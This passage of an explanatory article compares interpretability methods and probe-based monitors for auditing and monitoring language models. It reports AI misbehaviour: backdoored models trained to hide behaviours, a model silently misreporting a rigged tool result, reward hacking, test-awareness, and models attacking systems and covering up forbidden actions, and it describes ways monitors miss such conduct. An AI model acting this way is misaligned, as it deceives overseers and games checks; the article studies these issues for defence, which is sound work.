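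Detecting the problem before unfair verdicts appear would be even more useful. Karvonen and Marks tried this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Among models that looked fair in simple tests, those with more race and gender features influencing the verdict seemed to show larger gaps in realistic tests. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. Tripathy and Buckmann, using similar tools on Gemma-3 12B, found no features that clearly represented race, even though the average activations for the two groups of names differed.

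For now, an employer can respond to the gap between a model's answers and its representations without settling which beliefs about the candidates to attribute to the model. The midpoint edit changes activations only while the model is running, so the employer can use it for hiring decisions and turn it off when the same model answers a question about sarcoidosis.

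## How do top-down methods compare with mechanistic ones?

Karvonen and Marks made models' hiring decisions fairer without finding out how the name on a CV affected the decision. Mechanistic researchers want to explain such effects, so they need components that can be interpreted on their own. Single neurons long seemed unsuitable because many respond to unrelated things. One, for example, responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron.

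### Splitting an activation into features

Sparse autoencoders, which Karvonen and Marks used to look for race and gender features, are the best-known attempt to undo this packing. The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and there are usually many more of them than an activation has entries. The network approximates each activation h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

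where the amounts f₁, f₂ and f₃ are never negative and are mostly zero. In a common version, and leaving out a constant offset, training minimises

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activation. The second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (2.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Two different sums give exactly the right answer:

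1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

3.4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

The amounts add up to 3 in the first sum and 5.4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. With more features than dimensions, there are always many possible sums, and the penalty selects one of them.

Researchers, or a language model working for them, name a feature only after reading the passages in which it is strongest, whereas they choose the concept for a probe before training it.

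In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such features to investigate a version of Llama 3.3 70B. They had trained it to express scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, and not to admit this. They ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the strongest features at each token. Some of these concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. An AI agent that could see the list then asked the model about AI policy, and identified the hidden behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the list.

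### Tracing a circuit

Features describe what an activation contains at one point in the model. To find a circuit, researchers also have to work out how features affect each other and the output. One method estimates a feature's contribution to a particular answer as

contribution ≈ f(∇z · d)

where f is the amount of the feature, d is its direction, and z is the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. The part in brackets is the kind of sensitivity that Kim and colleagues calculated for "striped" and "zebra". Researchers repeat the calculation for the effects of earlier features on later ones, and draw the strongest links as an attribution graph.

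Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" became active at the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, its attention drew on both features, but more strongly on the one for the answer it had worked out first.

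With invented numbers, the "ends in 91" feature might have an amount of 6 and a sensitivity of 0.5, and the "ends in 92" feature an amount of 5 and a sensitivity of −0.4. Multiplying each amount by its sensitivity gives contributions of 3 and −2 to the score for 491 over 492, for a total of 1 in favour of 491.

An honesty probe might have flagged this answer, since the instructions told the model to report results accurately. But it couldn't have shown that 491 came from an earlier calculation. That origin makes the misreport look more like stubbornness than a plan to deceive. The graph, however, explains only one answer to one prompt and doesn't show how often the model ignores its tools.

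### The case against circuits

In 2023, Zou and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on circuits. The first was that finding a circuit took a lot of manual work, and researchers had managed it only for fairly narrow abilities, such as matching the text of an answer to its letter in a multiple-choice question.

This objection is somewhat weaker now that researchers have automated much of the search. For instance, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that uses gradients to trace circuits from start to finish. The components it returns still need to be interpreted, but a language model can do that too.

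The second reason was that Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits could, even in principle, fully explain a neural network. They cite experiments on residual networks, image models in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in language models. These networks kept working surprisingly well after researchers removed entire layers, and later studies found something similar in language models. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that successive layers gradually refine a shared representation. Removing a layer ought to break a network in which each component depended on the one before.

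But several layers can form a circuit without any one of them being necessary. Suppose five layers contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 to a screening model's score for "reject" over "accept", for a total of 4. Removing any one of them leaves at least 3, so the model still rejects. The five layers nonetheless produced the verdict together, and we can say what each contributed. The experiments therefore show that few layers are indispensable, but not that the network has no circuits.

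There is also evidence that a computation can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

Redundancy makes circuits harder to study. If a researcher switches off one of five parallel contributions and nothing happens, they may wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter. Removal tests on directions have the same problem, because a concept can survive elsewhere after erasure. So Zou and colleagues' argument is a good reason to expect complete circuit explanations to be long and difficult, but not a good reason to prefer directions.

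### Which methods work better?

Top-down methods tend to do better than mechanistic ones when researchers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. In the AxBench comparison, difference of means beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared trained classifiers with individual neurons, which they chose by looking at what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. These are respectable results for the bottom-up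 approach, since choosing the neurons needs no labelled data.

It is harder to find out what is wrong with a model when nobody has said what to look for. *AuditBench* tests this with 56 model organisms, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. To instil the behaviour, they used either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it.

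An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it won if any of them was right. With 16 attempts per model, that makes 896 investigations for each tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
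|---|---|---|
| **None** | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| **Text completion, with helper** | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| **User sampling, with helper** | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| **Prefilling, with helper** | The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| **The same three tools, without helper** | The agent has to write every input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
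| **Honesty steering** | The agent sees an additional answer, steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied inputs for the tool. None of the three best tools needs access to the model's internals.

Tools that read or change activations helped in some cases. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They succeeded with the model biased against AI regulation, but all the other tools that Sheshadri and colleagues mention did better there, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16.

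Reading internals may still be worthwhile. The helper seems to account for nearly all of the best tools' advantage, since without it they were no better than chatting. The sparse autoencoder was applied to activations from the same 50 general questions every time. If a behaviour appears only in unusual conversations, its features may not be active in any of those 50. A fairer comparison would also run the sparse autoencoder on the helper's varied inputs.

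The agent also used its tools poorly. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features. The models are also unusual, because researchers trained each one to have a single narrow trait, and a trait trained this way may leave clearer traces than one that emerges by itself.

### Unasked questions and wrong labels

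One of the models in *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. No tool that used activations helped the agent find this behaviour. With user sampling and the helper, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the model kept generating messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

This illustrates the main weakness of top-down methods. A probe could probably detect favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, but only if someone had thought of it and collected examples. A set of probes for honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking measures only those concepts, so good results on all three don't rule out other problems.

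A related danger is that steering a model towards a concept may make it give answers that fit the concept whether or not they are true. Honesty steering had a poor result, and the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

Bottom-up methods don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but someone has to interpret the features afterwards, and the interpretation can be wrong or incomplete. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so a researcher who searched such descriptions for the neuron behind either answer would miss it.

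An accurate feature label may not help either. Another *AuditBench* model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

A dictionary can also lack the concept altogether. This may be why Tripathy and Buckmann found no racial features in a model that distinguished racial groups of names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a clearer example in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a secret motive. The motive was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing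 chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model, presumably because that idea was too rare in its training data.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use ordinary English as the dictionary. The method needs three copies of a language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, learns to turn one of the target's activations into a short description. The third, the reconstructor, learns to turn the description back into an activation.

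If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

At each step, the verbaliser writes descriptions for a batch of activations. The reconstructor then adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the original activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement instead, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. In the released version, it writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to produce the kind that led to a better reconstruction.

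This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early experiments the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. For example, if the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The initial training on summaries reaches about 0.3 or 0.4, and the full procedure reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

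An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why it helps not to choose a concept first. It sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, descriptions of its activations referred repeatedly to Russian well before the answer began, as though the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers would have had little reason to train a probe for that concept, but the descriptions led them to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English and left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

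Activation oracles are models that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. But if a researcher asks one whether the model being studied represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence.

The researchers also tested the method on the version of Haiku 3.5 with the secret motive. An agent could win by discovering that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

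These figures are low, and they come from a single model. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The tool helped agents see what connected the model's odd habits, but it did not help them discover noticeably more of them. That fits quite well with *AuditBench*, where agents had to identify a behaviour and varied prompting worked best. Reading activations may be more useful for explaining a behaviour already noticed.

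### Can we believe the descriptions?

Natural language autoencoders produce some false claims. When Opus 4.6 was writing a poem about a rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against known answers.

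They therefore edited the descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In the poem, the model seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

That might mean only that the edit promoted words to do with mice. A second experiment addresses this objection. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model gave even numbers and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random vector had less effect. The edit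 didn't mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something about why the model was choosing even ones. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

They used a similar strategy to study whether models suspect they are being tested. Nobody can observe this directly, but some changes should make a model more or less suspicious. Descriptions suggested suspicion on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers rewrote 11 tests to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one. But on a test involving blackmail, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens per answer, and even the descriptions of tokens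 right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it.

Denamganaï raises a more basic problem, that the descriptions can be false even when the reconstruction score is good. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstructions would be just as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead everyone who read them.

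This particular failure seems not to be the main trouble in practice. In a natural language autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from a different family, which had never trained with the verbaliser, understood its descriptions about as well as the original partner. But the descriptions still left out too much. Denamganaï wrote short accounts of real conversations, then produced false versions by altering one or two claims, and had a judge pick out the true account. The score was the share of the distance between guesswork and perfection that the judge covered,

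gain = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

where the baseline comes from giving the judge the wrong evidence. If the baseline is 0.5, a score of 0.56 is a gain of 12%. That was the gain for Qwen when the judge read the descriptions, and for another model, Gemma-3-12B, it was about 25%. When the judge read the conversations themselves, the gain was 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, as one would expect from text that gets the theme right and the details wrong.

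Reading an activation to learn what a conversation says is an easy test, though it has no practical use when the conversation is available. Doing badly on it casts doubt on the claims that nobody can check. A probe can still do better when a researcher knows what to ask, as it did when Denamganaï tested whether a hint had caused the model's answer. Both tested models were fairly small, and the versions for larger models might be more precise.

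Another limit of the verbaliser is the compute it needs. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so describing each token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens, whereas a probe needs one dot product per token.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

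On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend what they already do. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one counts a "job" and how much attention one pays to weak activations.

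Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron adds the same word in both contexts, so it is not an exception. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits built from neurons are about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

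Readable parts are less useful if a researcher has to read too many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few matter at any one token. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model they tested, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

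This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, but it suggests that a complete explanation of a large model's output would involve a very long list of jobs, which is close to what worried Zou and colleagues. Readable neurons would still help a researcher explain a single suspicious answer, without having to train a separate dictionary first.

### A change of priorities

The two best-known groups working on mechanistic interpretability have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, and that it would measure its progress by experiment.

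Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand models' mechanisms, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Some of the reasons come from the needs of safety work. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. The other reasons are that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it.

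The team has given up explaining everything as its main goal, but this isn't a victory for the top-down approach. The team still wants to know what caused a particular behaviour, which a reading along a direction can't show. The old contrast between top-down and mechanistic methods fits its current work rather badly, because a description of an activation in English is neither a circuit nor a measurement of a concept chosen in advance.

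### Using the methods together

Yu and colleagues combined the two approaches in their study of moral foundations. They started with the top-down directions for fairness and other moral concerns described earlier, then used sparse autoencoders to look for narrower features related to each concern. They steered models with both the directions and the features to see whether moral judgements changed.

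The features can reveal what a direction is made of. Suppose a "fairness" direction v turns out to be a mixture of two perpendicular features of length 1, one for sharing things equally and one for legal proceedings:

v = 0.8 × (equal shares) + 0.6 × (legal proceedings)

A report of a court's timetable might contain 5 units of the second feature and none of the first. Its fairness reading would be 0.6 × 5 = 3, even though the report has nothing to do with fairness. A researcher could not detect this mistake from the reading alone, but one who knew the mixture could add neutral legal texts to the training examples and fit the direction again. The researcher can also use the concept to choose which few of the dictionary's many features to examine, which makes a wrong label easier to catch.

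The methods can also be used in sequence. In the case of the rigged arithmetic tool, the researchers first read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and was going back to that answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph then confirmed the part about the earlier calculation. Building a graph takes more work than reading a few descriptions, so it makes sense to save it for testing a specific hypothesis.

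| Approach | What it needs | What it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural analysis** | The model's answers to many varied prompts | Whether a model behaves in some way, and which changes to the prompt affect it | Behaviour that no prompt triggers, and how the model produces its answers |
| **Probes and directions** | Activations, and examples of a concept chosen in advance | How strongly a concept registers in an activation and, with interventions, whether changing it affects the output | Concepts that nobody thought of, and the difference between a concept and a close correlate |
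| **Sparse autoencoders** | Activations, a large training run, and labels for the features | Which learned features are active, including unexpected ones | Concepts missing from the dictionary, and anything the labels leave out |
| **Circuits** | The model's weights and activations, and components that mean something | How the model arrived at a particular output | How common the behaviour is, and explanations of long answers |
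| **Natural language autoencoders** | Activations, and the training of two more language models | What an activation seems to contain, without a concept chosen in advance | Fine details, information that the text leaves out, and how the model computed any of it |

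## Can a probe be relied on in a deployed model?

Researchers tested most of the probes described so far on datasets in which lies were common and every answer had a label. On a public chatbot, nearly all the responses may be honest, and nobody labels them. Users also have longer conversations and raise subjects the tests didn't cover, and the developer keeps changing the model. Any of these differences can make a probe with excellent test results much less useful.

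### When lies are rare

Suppose a model writes a million responses, 100 of them deceptive. A probe catches 90% of the deceptive ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means that it flags 1% of the honest ones. Then

correct alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The probe raises about 10,090 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred are correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, the probe would raise about 190 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. Nearly half of the alarms would then be correct, and reviewing them all would take about 16 hours.

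AUROC barely registers this improvement. If a probe gives only two scores, "alarm" and "no alarm", and ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest responses it clears:

1% false alarms: (0.9 + 0.99)/2 = 0.945

0.01% false alarms: (0.9 + 0.9999)/2 ≈ 0.950

AUROC compares one random lie with one random honest response, so it doesn't account for honest responses outnumbering lies 10,000 to one. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of identical denials, with the written reasoning removed, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.995 but flagged 3% of the honest denials. At that rate, a million honest responses would produce 30,000 false alarms.

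Confirming that a false-alarm rate is as low as 0.01% is also hard. A researcher would need about 30,000 honest responses with no false alarms to be 95% confident of it. The labels would have to be extremely accurate too. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong. If the errors are equally common among lies and honest answers, even a perfect probe would seem to have a false-alarm rate of 0.74%, because it would flag the lies mislabelled as honest.

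The problem is worse for agents because a monitor may check them at every step. If each step of an honest 50-step task has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice, false alarms at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, which lowers the figure. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found that general follow-up questions caused false alarms in the long BashArena tasks, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what an agent might be doing wrong can't make the question that specific.

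### A cheap first check

The great advantage of a probe is that the model has already computed the activations it needs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the cost of reading every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe performs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

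operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion operations to read the same token, over 20,000 times as many.

A developer can therefore run a probe on every response and send only the suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more compute. Suppose a language model rechecks the 10,090 alarms in the example, and also catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 180 alarms remain, of which 81 are for actual lies, and the language model has read only 1% of the responses. If both monitors tend to wrongly flag the same honest responses, however, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

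Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found some support for combining a probe with a text classifier. On attempts to get past a model's safeguards, a probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They built a system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, and suspicious ones go to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

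The probe has to work while the model is still writing, but its training labels describe only whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the score over 16 tokens and weight the error at each point in proportion to e^z, where z is that average. For three points with averages of −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5% of the weight, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the training error.

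The researchers tried the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure how many dangerous exchanges the system missed. For that, the researchers relied on people trying to get past the system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

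These results don't carry over easily to lie detection. A reviewer can read a response and judge whether it would help someone build a weapon, but if a model lies about its own beliefs, the text may contain nothing that lets a reviewer or a second monitor confirm the probe's alarm.

Anthropic also runs monitors that aren't probes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after responding. This takes little extra compute, again because the model has already processed the conversation, and it adds only a few tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those figures measure agreement with another monitor, which makes mistakes of its own. Self-assessment has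 also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It is better suited to catching dishonest users than a dishonest model, because the model might lie in its assessment too.

Anthropic bases some monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

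### Longer prompts and harder cases

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of how probes degrade. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's prompts, and nearly all of them were trained on short ones. The researchers then added so much code to the test prompts that ordinary ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

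A simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, which dilutes the evidence of a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 2, which might well trigger an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt it is almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, any of which could score high by chance.

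The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. They compared it with simpler probes, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts as text:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe, average over all tokens** | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
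| **Linear probe, highest moving average** | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| **Selected probe** | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The selected probe was less reliable when the attack itself changed. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively. A language model can use all its knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar request, whereas the probe depends on the request producing activations like those in its training data.

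To avoid bothering ordinary users, the researchers set thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. Even so, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. When it referred the 8% of cases it was least certain about to a language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the estimates had wide uncertainty. Google drew on these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

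### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, as when a coding agent looks up the expected test results and writes a program that returns them. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire tested probes for reward hacking on three open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. According to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the models hacked in 50% to 96% of their attempts, depending on the model and which of three benchmarks was used. The hacking included reasoning about hidden tests, and copying remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem independently.

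The researchers fitted a difference-of-means direction to simple, artificial examples of code. To find out what the direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages with the highest readings. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought.

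The passages make it more plausible that the direction represents gaming a measure, and not just a quirk of the code examples. But both passages describe cheating by someone or something else, so the direction may respond to the topic as well as the act. It might activate, for example, when a model helps a student with an essay on exam fraud. The passages also don't establish that a model "knows" it is cheating, as the title puts it, since that would require the model to apply the concept to its own behaviour.

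A probe's alarms are more likely to be correct when hacking is common. If half of all attempts involve hacking, a probe that catches 90% of the hacks with a 1% false-alarm rate will be right in about 99% of its alarms. In the earlier example, with 100 lies in a million responses, the same probe was right in less than 1% of its alarms. Goodfire proposes using its probes during training, to pause runs and find faulty tasks that reward cheating. A developer can accept more false alarms during training than on a public chatbot, since an unnecessary pause doesn't interrupt a customer.

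### After the model changes

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one model's activations. Further training may rotate the direction that the probe reads, or shift all the readings. When the threshold is strict, even a small shift can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the readings for honest responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.72 then flags 0.01% of them. If an update raises every reading by 0.5, the same threshold flags 0.064%, so a million honest responses produce about 640 false alarms instead of 100. The AUROC doesn't change, because the responses are still in the same order.

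The developer can correct this without labels by moving the threshold until the probe flags the intended share of recent responses, since almost all the traffic is honest. Checking that the probe still catches lies is much harder, because it requires new examples of lies from the updated model.

Some monitors still work after further training. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built one from an early version of a coding model, using a method that summarises how activations change as the model works. The monitor was built without examples of the model's own reward hacking. After reinforcement learning made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it and identified where it occurred. This is encouraging for updates to the same model, but a replacement with a different architecture may have activations of a different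 length, in which case the old probe can't run on it.

Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less informative. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger for automated monitors in general.

### What could an auditor ask for?

Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that fairness audits also examine representations and include steering experiments, because output tests can miss internal bias. They could do this because anyone can download the models they studied. When a lender rents a closed model, a regulator usually can't examine or steer the model's representations, and the lender may not be able to either.

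A regulator can make some useful requests without access to activations. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model keep rewriting the mortgage prompt, and it found versions that contained no explicit request for bias but made the decisions significantly biased against applicants with black-associated names. They also made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. A regulator who can write prompts and see the decisions could run a similar prompt search, and could reasonably require a new audit whenever a lender changes its instructions or fine-tunes its model.

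An auditor needs activations for pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name to test whether the name changes the model's internal assessment of creditworthiness. The provider could run the auditor's prompts and return the activations without handing over the model's weights. If it returned only readings along its own "creditworthiness" direction, the auditor would have to trust that this direction measured creditworthiness. Steering and erasure tests require more access, because someone has to change activations while the model runs. The auditor should be able to choose the size of the change and compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size.

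If a company relies on a probe in a deployed model, an auditor could also ask for the probe's threshold, the share of responses it flags, the results of human reviews, and the date it was last checked after an update. Breaking down false alarms by language or dialect would show whether the probe burdens some groups of users more than others.

Missed cases are harder to audit. In the first example, the probe missed ten lies among about 990,000 unflagged responses. A random sample of 10,000 of these responses would contain 0.1 missed lies on average, so the auditor would probably find none. Planting known lies in the traffic is more practical, though it only tests the kinds of lie that someone thought to plant.

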